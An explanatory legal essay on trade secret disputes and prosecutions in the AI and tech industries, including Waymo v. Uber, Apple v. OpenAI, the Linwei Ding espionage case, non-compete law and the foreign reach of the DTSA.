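Plaintiffs have sometimes found enough evidence without access to a rival's servers. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a dispute between two self-driving car companies, the defendants showed advanced driving abilities ten weeks after an engineer had left WeRide. Beck Reed Riden recounts that WeRide's expert considered independent development in that time impossible. The rival had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did but most competitors did not. The expert said this was consistent with use of WeRide's code, and the court granted a preliminary injunction. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), the plaintiff pointed to identical bugs in the two companies' software.

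These methods work less well for AI know-how. A language model has no visible hardware to inspect, and Cedar's customers cannot see the order in which it trained on its data. A sudden improvement in mathematics might come from Alder's formula, a better dataset or more computing power. Ten weeks may also no longer be implausibly short when AI agents run the experiments. Copied code is easier to trace because it can carry over a distinctive error or an internal name, but only someone who can read Cedar's code will find it.

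### Two cases with evidence about the company

Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, had much better evidence when it sued Uber in February 2017. Anthony Levandowski, a senior engineer on the project, had downloaded about 14,000 files in December 2015, left the next month and founded a self-driving truck company, Otto. Uber agreed to buy Otto in 2016. Waymo grew suspicious when a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee on an email containing an Uber circuit board design that looked like Waymo's.

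Uber's conduct before it bought Otto also counted against it. Uber had commissioned an investigation of Otto's staff, which found that Levandowski still had Google files. It had also agreed to cover some of his legal risks. In May 2017, Judge Alsup found that Uber probably knew, or at least should have known, that Levandowski had kept the files. He ordered Uber to keep Levandowski away from work on lidar, a type of laser sensor, and Uber fired him later that month.

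Even so, Waymo struggled to show how much of its know-how had reached Uber's products. The companies settled on the fifth day of trial, in February 2018. Uber gave Waymo shares then worth about $245 million and agreed not to use its confidential information in its hardware or software. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft and received an 18-month sentence, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served it.

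Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 10 July 2026, resembles *Waymo* more than xAI's case because Apple accuses a senior officer of the new employer. Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, had spent 24 years at Apple and co-founded io Products, which OpenAI acquired. Apple alleges that Tan told job applicants to bring Apple parts to their interviews (So, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI in California court over alleged trade secret theft*). It also alleges that another defendant, the electrical engineer Chang Liu, kept an Apple device after leaving for OpenAI and used it to download hardware files.

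If Apple proves the allegation about the interviews, OpenAI could hardly call Tan's conduct a new hire's private wrongdoing, because he would have been recruiting on its behalf. Apple says it wrote to OpenAI about its concerns in February, and such a letter could also help show that OpenAI had reason to know. By August, Apple suspected at least 11 more former employees and accused OpenAI of "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, so 12 or 15 suspects do not by themselves show a company policy.

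OpenAI says it has seen nothing to support Apple's claims and does not want other companies' secrets. The case is about consumer hardware rather than training methods. This probably makes it easier to investigate, because investigators can look for specific items, such as a metal part or a design file, that someone may have brought to an interview.

On 13 October, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some evidence early, including the guides it used to interview Apple candidates for its consumer hardware group, and allowed depositions of Tan and Liu. He found that Apple had good reason to worry about losing computer logs. But he refused Apple's request for all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries, and called Apple's definition of "Apple Originated Information" "amorphous". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple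 Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) describes the order and a disagreement between experts. Apple's expert concluded that Liu had used an Apple trade secret file in March 2026, two months after joining OpenAI, while the defendants' expert found no evidence that he had used such a file with any AI platform.

Davila had reportedly said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple a preliminary injunction, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). The defendants instead agreed not to access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information, and to let Apple's expert inspect copies of employees' devices and accounts that hold it. Davila approved the agreement on 16 October, which made the injunction request moot. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) noted a week later that no court had decided whether anyone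 took a trade secret.

OpenAI, in turn, alleged that a worker who had returned to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts. It asked for time to consider counterclaims. Apple said it could not find any of OpenAI's confidential information, Bot Mutiny reported.

### An engineer who remembers a training schedule

These disputes all involve files or devices, which someone can search for. Suppose instead that an engineer leaves Alder for Cedar with an empty laptop but remembers Alder's training schedule. For the first 85% of training, mathematics makes up 10% of the data. For the last 15%, Alder raises that share to 40% and adjusts the model's weights at a tenth of the earlier rate. Other developers have published the general idea of saving high-quality mathematics for the end, but nobody outside Alder knows these numbers or how well they work together. Assume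 they qualify as a trade secret.

| What happens at Cedar | Is the engineer liable? | Is Cedar liable? |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer works on something else and never mentions the schedule | No | No |
| A manager asks about past work, and the engineer describes it in general terms | No | No |
| The engineer enters Alder's numbers into Cedar's training configuration without telling anyone where they came from | Yes, for use | Probably, through vicarious liability |
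| A manager asks for Alder's numbers, and the engineer gives them | Yes, for disclosure | Yes, for inducing the disclosure and acquiring the secret, even if Cedar never uses it |
| The engineer suggests adding more mathematics near the end, and Cedar finds its own numbers by experiment | Probably not | Probably not |

The last row is the most realistic and the hardest to judge. The suggestion is close to published knowledge, but the engineer is confident in it because of Alder's private experiments. If Cedar ran 30 small tests at shares from 15% to 60% and settled on 35%, its records would support independent development. If its configuration instead jumped from 10% to 40% in the engineer's second week, with no tests in between, a court could infer that the engineer had supplied the number.

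Alder will probably never see either configuration. It would need some reason to suspect Cedar, and under the *xAI* rulings, the engineer's move to a similar job would not be enough. Alder may therefore want a court to keep the engineer out of that job.

### Whether a court can stop the move

*PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995) is the best-known decision in favour of such an order. William Redmond, a senior manager at PepsiCo, knew its pricing and distribution plans for the coming year when he accepted a job at Quaker Oats, which sold the competing drinks Gatorade and Snapple. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but not a non-compete agreement. PepsiCo argued that he could not help relying on what he knew when he made decisions for Quaker, though it did not accuse him of stealing documents.

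The federal appeals court in Chicago accepted this theory, called inevitable disclosure. It compared PepsiCo to a coach whose player had joined the opposing team "playbook in hand" before a big game. The court upheld an order that kept Redmond out of the relevant work for about five months. His behaviour also mattered, because the trial judge thought he had not been fully honest with PepsiCo about his plans.

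Alder could make a similar argument under Illinois law. Anyone planning Cedar's next training run has to choose how much mathematics to include at the end, and the engineer cannot make that choice without remembering Alder's figure of 40%. Cedar could weaken the claim that disclosure was inevitable by giving the engineer other work for a few months.

California courts reject the inevitable disclosure doctrine. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a sales executive had moved between two lock makers that both sold to Home Depot. The appeals court said the doctrine would impose a non-compete agreement after the fact on an employee who had never agreed to one. A non-compete is a promise not to work for a competitor, usually for a set time after leaving. California has made nearly all such promises by employees void since 1872. Since 2024, it has also declared them unenforceable regardless of where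 the employee signed.

The DTSA falls between these two. It allows courts to stop threatened misappropriation, but an injunction may not "prevent a person from entering into an employment relationship". A court may set conditions on the new job only if there is evidence that the employee threatens to misuse a secret, and what the employee knows is not enough by itself. An order also may not conflict with a state law against restraints on people's work, so a plaintiff cannot avoid California's rules by suing under the federal statute. But the DTSA does not override state law, so Alder could still ask for a *PepsiCo* order under Illinois law.

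The order against Li shows what a court can still do under the federal limit. Lin barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI, which for an AI engineer is close to a ban on taking the job. But she had evidence about copied files, and the restriction was to end once xAI confirmed that they had been deleted. An order against Alder's engineer could not end that way because there would be no files to delete. Under the DTSA, Alder would need other evidence of a threat, such as a message in which the engineer offered the schedule to Cedar.

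### The case for letting people move

Ronald Gilson's *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) credits California's ban on non-competes with part of Silicon Valley's success. Gilson built on AnnaLee Saxenian's comparison of Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston, which was a strong competitor in the 1970s but later fell behind. Engineers in Silicon Valley changed jobs more often and took practical knowledge with them, so companies learned from one another's work. Massachusetts employers could keep that knowledge in-house by enforcing non-competes.

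Gilson also explains why companies did not choose this arrangement themselves. Each company would like to hire freely from its competitors while restraining its own staff, but if every company restrains its staff, they all lose the flow of knowledge. California's ban prevented that outcome, although legislators enacted it in the nineteenth century, before computer companies existed.

A comparison of two regions cannot show much about cause, since they also differed in their universities, investors and customers. Later researchers looked for places where the law had changed. Michigan began to allow non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when a new antitrust law repealed an old ban. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) used patent records to follow inventors there and found that their mobility fell by about 8% relative to that of inventors in states that still did not enforce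 non-competes. Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) found that mobility then rose by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%.

The effect on innovation is harder to measure. Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei (2023) studied many changes in state law and found that a typical increase in the enforceability of noncompete agreements reduced patenting by 16% to 19% over the following ten years. Andrea Contigiani, David Hsu and Iwan Barankay (2018) found that state adoption of inevitable disclosure also reduced inventors' patenting. But patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, especially in AI, because a company that can keep secrets more easily may patent less without inventing less, and AI developers patent few of their training methods anyway.

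Still, the history of the AI industry fits Gilson's account. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and a one-year non-compete would at least have delayed them. OpenAI accused xAI of suing partly to intimidate employees who might want to leave. A lawsuit can intimidate employees even if it fails, especially engineers who cannot afford a long case.

### The case for stronger restraint

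Supporters of restricting job moves between rivals argue that Alder may spend $50 million on experiments to find its schedule, while Cedar can get the result by offering one engineer a few million dollars. If this happens often, Alder has less reason to run the experiments. It may also divide its staff into small groups that each know only part of the system, which protects secrets but slows the work. Supporters also argue that a restriction on taking certain jobs is far easier to enforce than a ban on misuse, which may do little because stolen knowledge is so hard to trace in a finished model.

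There is some evidence that enforcing non-competes encourages companies to invest. Evan Starr (2019) found that workers in occupations where non-competes are common received about 14% more training in states with average enforcement than in states with none, although they earned about 4% less. Annamaria Conti (2014) found that companies took on riskier research when states enforced non-competes more strongly. Jessica Jeffers (2024) found that when enforcement was stronger, established companies in knowledge-intensive industries invested more, but fewer new companies formed.

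The studies agree that restraints keep people in their jobs, and they mostly suggest that established employers gain at the expense of workers and new companies. They are much less informative about the few companies that train the largest AI models, where a single experiment can cost millions and the engineers are among the best-paid employees in the world. High pay makes the exploitation of workers less of a worry, but it doesn't address Gilson's point about the flow of knowledge.

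Minnesota banned nearly all new non-competes for employees in 2023, and North Dakota and Oklahoma also void most of them, but most states still allow them in some form. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationally in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck down the rule, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. Florida, by contrast, decided that year to allow restraints of up to four years for some highly paid employees. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind has used non-competes of up to a year for some AI staff in Britain, who stay on its payroll during that time.

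Four years is far longer than most AI know-how stays valuable. If Alder can expect its rivals to find the schedule themselves within about ten months, a paid break of three to six months would protect a good part of its lead. The schedule would become obsolete early in a four-year ban, and for the rest of it Alder would be keeping a skilled engineer from competing with it.

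## Theft for a foreign state

Alder can sue an engineer who takes its secrets to Cedar, but only a prosecutor can seek a prison sentence. Section 1832 of the Economic Espionage Act (EEA) covers ordinary trade secret theft, and section 1831 covers economic espionage, in which the thief intends to benefit a foreign government or knows that the theft will benefit one. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, of both crimes after a trial in January 2026, but the judge later overturned the economic espionage convictions.

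### The elements of each offence

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Knowingly stealing or copying a trade secret without permission, or knowingly receiving, buying or possessing a stolen one | The same |
| Who is meant to gain | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
| Kind of gain | Economic | Any benefit |
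| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know it will happen | Not required |
| Link to commerce | The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Not required |
| Maximum for a person, per count | 10 years and a $250,000 fine | 15 years and a $5 million fine |

Both sections also cover attempts and conspiracies, so a thief who fails can still go to prison.

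Carelessness can be enough for a civil claim, but to convict someone of a crime, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt what the defendant actually knew and intended. Birch might lose a lawsuit for failing to notice that Alder's formula was stolen, but it would not have committed either offence.

Economic espionage requires a link to a foreign state, but in other ways it is broader than trade secret theft. Suppose an engineer gives Alder's design for monitoring its models to a foreign security agency out of patriotism. A theft charge might fail because nobody expected to make money, but an espionage charge could still succeed because any benefit to the foreign government is enough.

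A "foreign instrumentality" is an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. A state-owned chipmaker qualifies, and a public university may. A private startup does not qualify just because it is in China. If the engineer sold Alder's formula to such a startup, prosecutors could easily charge theft, but for espionage they would have to prove that the engineer intended the sale to benefit the Chinese state or knew that it would.

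### What Ding took

Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied material from internal documents and uploaded it to a personal cloud account. He took 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The prosecution focused on 105 of them, totalling more than 2,000 pages.

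The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorted the alleged secrets into seven categories. Three concerned Google's own AI chips: the internal specifications of the chip's main components, the design of the machines and systems built from the chips, and the software that divides work among thousands of them. Two covered the equivalent machines and software for graphics processors, which Google buys from another company. The last two covered a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines, and the card's software. Ding had taken detailed plans for the kind of computer that trains large models, but none of the categories included a model's weights or the method for training it.

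### The two Chinese companies

Ding made his first uploads in the same month as his first video call with Yuan Ye, chairman of the startup Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology. Rongshu was a private company that worked on data security and had funding from the payments firm Ant Group. In June 2022, it offered to make Ding chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and stock. He accepted without telling Google.

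The Wire China, a business magazine, describes an exchange from that August in which Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's software team about Google's internal document library. Ding put it off until his return to China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding answered that it applied to the documents but that "knowledge is not" restricted after someone leaves the job. He was wrong that former employees are free to use secrets they remember, but his answer shows that he knew the documents were confidential.

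By February 2023, the two men were planning to buy a large number of Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer that could train a language model. They met several well-known investors in April, but none invested. One thought the pitch needed more technical detail. Ding left Rongshu at the end of the month.

He then set up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to sell software for making thousands of AI chips work together. MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup programme, accepted Zhisuan and agreed to invest in return for 7% of the company. In November 2023, Ding presented the company to investors in Beijing while still on Google's payroll. According to a company document from that week, Zhisuan planned to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

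Zhisuan's contacts with the Chinese state began that autumn. Ding met Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, and told MiraclePlus that Lingang would invest 10 million yuan under certain conditions. He also visited a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing. Zhisuan signed a cooperation agreement with an institute at a university in Sichuan, and it listed the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon and a government think tank as prospective customers. In December, Ding applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he would help give China computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". The Chinese government sponsors such programmes to bring in people with expertise from abroad.

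Google questioned him that month about a smaller set of uploads. He denied planning to leave and signed a statement saying he had deleted any confidential material. Google closed the matter, then received an outside tip about his presentation in Beijing and found the earlier uploads in its logs. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

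### The verdict

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of theft. In February 2025, they expanded the case to fourteen counts, with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secret.

At trial, his lawyers argued that he had taken notes to record his own work, and that the documents did not meet the definition of a trade secret. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the documents to anyone or even opened them after uploading them. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could reproduce all or part of Google's system from the 105 documents.

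These points did not help much against the theft counts, because section 1832 punishes taking a secret with the required intent, whether or not the thief uses it. A stolen document only has to contain a trade secret, even if it isn't enough to rebuild the whole system. The jurors had to mark on their verdict form which documents contained one.

The jury deliberated for less than three hours and convicted Ding on all fourteen counts on 29 January 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes an FBI official calling this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

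Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports. But he put off deciding whether the government had also proved that Ding meant to benefit China, and on 20 August he acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts.

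### Why the espionage counts failed

The main problem for the prosecution was timing. A thief must have the criminal intent at the time of the theft, but Ding's uploads ended in the spring of 2023, and the evidence about state-owned partners and the talent programme dated from September to December of that year. The gap was even longer for 55 of the 105 documents, which Ding had uploaded by the end of July 2022, when he was negotiating with a private company and Zhisuan did not yet exist.

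Prosecutors first argued that the jury could infer from what Ding did in late 2023 that he had planned it all along, perhaps since May 2022. Chhabria called this "too great a leap". Although people often reveal an old plan by carrying it out, Ding's plans had changed several times. He had taken a job at Rongshu, switched to building a supercomputer after ChatGPT appeared, failed to raise money and started again with a different company.

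They also pointed out that Ding had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer in December 2023, after his meetings with state-owned companies. If the download was a theft, the intent and the theft would have occurred at the same time. Chhabria doubted that a person can steal the same documents twice by moving them to another device. He also said the government had never presented the download to the jury as a theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

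A different indictment might have avoided part of this difficulty. Section 1831 also covers knowingly possessing a stolen secret, and Ding still had Google's secrets in December. But every count in the indictment covered a period ending on 17 April 2023.

Even that might not have been enough, because Chhabria also found the evidence from late 2023 weak. Nothing at trial suggested that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. Chhabria concluded that by the end of 2023 Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

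This part of the reasoning is easier to dispute than the part about timing. A state-owned company that buys a working supercomputer benefits from it, even if the seller cares only about the money, and section 1831 applies to someone who *knows* that a foreign government will benefit. But the Chinese state owns a large part of the economy. If hoping to sell to a state-owned customer were enough, almost any theft for a Chinese startup could count as espionage, and section 1832 would rarely be needed in such cases. An appeals court that agreed with Chhabria about timing would not need to settle this question.

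Chhabria also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026), the defence lawyers Adams and Brown conclude from the case that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. Ineptitude is no defence to theft, and Ding was still convicted of it. His ineptitude mattered to the espionage counts because the government's theory required him to have held a plan for a year and a half, and little about his conduct looked planned.

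An earlier ruling had seemed to favour the prosecution. In 2025, Ding asked Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused, writing that the word "espionage" in the section's title did not change its text, which requires no such involvement (Courthouse News). Even then, he thought the claim that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself "seems dubious" (Law360's *USA v. Ding*).

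The two rulings are consistent. The first held that the Chinese government did not have to have done anything, while the second concerned what Ding had to have intended or known. Somebody who steals a chip design to give to a foreign ministry commits economic espionage even if the ministry has never heard of the thief. But prosecutors usually prove intent through communications, payments or a documented relationship with the state, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out. A thief who acts alone may leave no such evidence, so the charge is available but hard to prove.

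Chhabria called the case "the rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence on one element (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*). Prosecutors can appeal an acquittal that follows a jury conviction, because a win would restore the jury's verdict without a second trial.

### A year less a day

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding on the seven theft counts to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000.

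Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), they argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show he had intended to cause any. They cited the judge's findings that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his company off the ground.

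The federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must consult but need not follow, base the recommended punishment for theft largely on the dollar amount of the loss. This works well for stolen cash but badly for copied know-how, because the owner still has the original. Suppose someone copies the weights of a model that cost $100 million to train, and the FBI recovers the thief's only copy before anyone runs it. A court could put the loss at $100 million if it counts the cost of development, or close to nothing if it counts only the harm the developer suffered, and the recommended sentence could differ by many years as a result.

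The length of Ding's sentence, 364 days, may have to do with immigration. Ding is a Chinese national with a US green card, and immigration law treats a theft offence with a sentence of a year or more as an "aggravated felony", which makes deportation very hard to avoid. His sentence falls just short of that threshold, though he could still face deportation on other grounds. A sentence two days longer might have meant less time in prison, because federal prisoners can earn credit for good behaviour only on terms of more than a year.

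Ding is appealing his conviction, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Cases with a clearer buyer or a clearer spy

Prosecutors had much better evidence of a state's involvement against Xu Yanjun, because he was an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. Xu sought out experts at Western aviation companies and invited them to China, supposedly to give academic talks. One of them was an engineer at GE Aviation who knew about the company's composite fan blades for jet engines. After the FBI learned of the contact, the engineer cooperated and arranged to meet Xu in Belgium. Police arrested Xu there in April 2018, and Belgium extradited him to the United States that October.

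In November 2021, a jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu of attempting and conspiring to commit both economic espionage and trade secret theft. Because he was an intelligence officer, there was no question whether he meant to benefit the Chinese government or only to make money from it. He had travelled to a country that would extradite him, an unusual mistake for an intelligence officer. He was sentenced to 20 years but went home in a prisoner exchange in November 2024, about six and a half years after his arrest.

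A contract can prove a defendant's link to a foreign state almost as well as a job can. Walter Liew, the defendant in the white pigment case, sold DuPont's manufacturing methods to companies in the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, under contracts worth more than $20 million. A jury convicted him of economic espionage in 2014, and he was sentenced to 15 years. According to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, the Justice Department pursued Pangang itself for 15 years, but dropped the charges in July 2026, about a week into the trial, and cannot bring them again.

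Some thefts with a foreign connection never lead to an espionage charge. Peter Williams, an Australian, ran Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the United States and its allies. He stole at least eight components of these tools and sold them to a Russian broker that promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The broker, Operation Zero, advertised itself as a supplier to the Russian government. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) identifies it as a business of the Russian national Sergey Zelenyuk. Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft under section 1832 and was sentenced to more than seven years in prison.

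Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, had applied to Chinese talent programmes, as Ding had. He copied more than 3,600 files from an employer near Los Angeles, including designs for sensors that detect missile launches and help fighter aircraft evade heat-seeking missiles. He too pleaded guilty only to theft. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison and ordered him to pay $77,408 in restitution and a $100,000 fine, according to the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*.

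Williams and Gong both received far longer sentences than Ding for the same offence. Williams was paid for tools that the buyer could use straight away, and Gong took military technology. Ding's files were valuable, but nobody showed that they had helped anyone. Prosecutors should probably rely on section 1832 unless they have messages, payments or a contract connecting the thief to a state. If someone stole a leading model's weights and sold them to a broker, a theft charge alone could bring a long sentence, and prosecutors would not have to prove who the broker's customers were.

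In a more recent case from the AI industry, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 who was accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used, TechSpot reported that month in *OpenAI employee arrested...*. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November. No court has decided what happened or for whose benefit, so it is too early to say whether the case involved theft for a foreign state.

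### Whether prosecutors single out people of Chinese origin

In 2018, Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage and other theft of technology for China's benefit. Many of the resulting cases did not involve theft. *MIT Technology Review* found in 2021 that only about a quarter of the initiative's cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. In several of the best-known cases, prosecutors accused university researchers of hiding links to Chinese institutions when they applied for American grants.

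Anming Hu, a nanotechnology professor at the University of Tennessee, was the first professor charged under the China Initiative to go to trial. The FBI first suspected him of espionage, but prosecutors charged him with fraud and false statements, alleging that he hid a connection to Beijing University of Technology while NASA funded his work. The jury could not agree on a verdict. Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu in September 2021. CSET's *Professor acquittal is China Initiative out of control* quotes the judge's finding that there was no evidence Hu had ever worked with a Chinese university on the NASA research.

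The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, then head of its national security division, said a review had found no sign that bias influenced any decision to prosecute. But he accepted that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful impression that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

Ding's prosecution came later, but Chhabria had a similar worry about it. At a hearing in April 2025, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, Law360 reported. Ding's lawyers later argued that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. Chhabria rejected that claim in June 2026.

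Casey Boome, one of the prosecutors, told the jury that the crime was taking Google's technology and then offering to help a foreign government build the same thing, and that starting a company in China or wanting China to succeed is not a crime. The department's more general reply is that its cases reflect where the threat comes from. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said in 2020 that the bureau was opening a new counterintelligence case related to China "about every 10 hours", and that nearly half of its active counterintelligence cases were linked to China (California Insider's *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Infrastructure Secrets for Chinese Ventures*). China's talent programmes also recruit heavily among Chinese scientists and engineers abroad, so even a fair investigator would probably find more suspects among them.

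Wray's figures cannot settle the matter, because an agency that investigates one group more closely will open more cases against its members. Case outcomes are better evidence. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (Kim, 2018) examined a sample of EEA prosecutions and used defendants' names to estimate their ethnic background. People with Chinese names made up 17% of defendants before 2009 and 52% from 2009 to 2015. About one in five defendants with Asian names was never convicted of espionage or another serious crime, roughly twice the rate for other defendants. This suggests prosecutors were bringing weaker cases against defendants with Asian names.

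The failures may have another explanation. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, notes that Chinese economic espionage cases succeed less often than others under similar statutes because intent to benefit Beijing is hard to prove. If prosecutors mostly use section 1831 against people with links to China, those defendants will more often escape conviction even if every decision to charge them was made in good faith. This is only a partial defence, because prosecutors know how hard this intent is to prove and choose whether to bring charges that require it.

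Suppose a French engineer at Google had copied the same files as Ding, founded a startup in Paris, quoted France's national AI strategy in a pitch to investors and applied for a government grant. Founders all over Europe quote such strategies and apply for such grants, and section 1831 applies to France as much as to China. Prosecutors would very likely charge this engineer with theft, but it is hard to imagine them adding seven counts of espionage for France. The criticism is therefore strong against Ding's espionage counts, which Chhabria threw out, but weak against the theft counts, which are based on his taking files and lying.

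Singling people out would also harm the companies these laws are meant to protect. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, and 37% in the United States. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, Yu Xie and colleagues found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers. Engineers at AI companies may feel differently, since the China Initiative's most controversial cases concerned academics. But if such fears lead a researcher to leave an AI developer for a laboratory in Beijing, the researcher's know-how goes there too.

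## When the secret or the taker is in another country

If Linwei Ding had caught his flight to Beijing in January 2024, American prosecutors could still have charged him, but they probably could not have tried him. China has no extradition treaty with the United States and does not extradite its own citizens. A company that sues someone abroad can have the same problem, with a good claim and no way to act on it. The value of its claim depends on four separate questions:

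1. Does the law of the country where it sues apply to what the taker did?
2. Does the court there have power over the taker?
3. Can the company get the evidence?
4. Can it enforce a judgment where the taker has money?

### How far American law reaches

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. Congress did so for trade secrets in 1996, in section 1837 of the chapter that contains the EEA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*, the EEA's offences cover conduct abroad if the offender is a US national or if someone commits an act in the United States that furthers the crime. The section also covers conduct abroad by permanent residents and companies formed under American law.

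Congress wrote section 1837 to apply to crimes. Twenty years later, it added the DTSA's civil claim to the same chapter and left the section unchanged. Samplin and Hart report in *Questions Linger About DTSA's Scope After Motorola Ruling* (2024) that federal trial courts in six states have read the section as covering civil suits too. The Seventh Circuit was the first appeals court to decide the question, in *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024).

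Motorola and Hytera are the main competitors in the world market for two-way radios, which police forces and fire brigades use. In 2006, Hytera, a Chinese company, was failing to develop digital radios as good as Motorola's, according to the court's opinion, reprinted in Hytera's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025). In June 2007, its chief executive approached G.S. Kok, a Motorola engineer in Malaysia, and recruited him with shares later worth about $2.5 million. Kok then helped Hytera hire two colleagues, one of whom secretly worked for both companies for a time. The two colleagues downloaded more than 10,000 technical documents. Hytera's engineers copied parts of Motorola's source code, including minor coding errors, into Hytera's products.

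Hytera gives a different account in its petition, saying that it learned of the thefts only when Motorola sued in 2017. But a jury found against Hytera. On appeal, the company did not contest its liability but challenged the monetary award, especially the part based on sales outside the United States.

Hytera's main argument was that section 1837 does not apply to civil claims. The section requires an act in furtherance of "the offense", and the Supreme Court had held in 2015 that "offense" in this part of the US Code means a crime. The Seventh Circuit answered that section 1837 applies to "this chapter", which now includes the civil claim, and that the Supreme Court had accepted that "offense" can sometimes have a broader meaning. The Seventh Circuit also relied on Congress's purpose, since the lawmakers who passed the DTSA were worried about theft abroad.

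Motorola still had to show that Hytera had acted in the United States. The theft had happened in Malaysia and the engineering in China, but Hytera had promoted and demonstrated its radios at American trade shows. The court counted this marketing as use of the secrets and as an act in furtherance of a single worldwide offence. Motorola could therefore recover for every foreign sale in the period the DTSA covered. Mintz's *Trade Secret Thieves Beware* (2024) quotes the rule that damages are recoverable "wherever in the world the rest of the underlying conduct occurred".

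According to a post on LexBlog, the court set no minimum for how important the American act must be. A Chinese developer that trained a model with Alder's stolen formula might satisfy the test by demonstrating the model at a conference in San Francisco or selling access to American customers. Uploading the weights to an American website could also be enough, though no court has decided that. Renting American servers to train the model would be a clearer case, because the training is itself a use of the formula.

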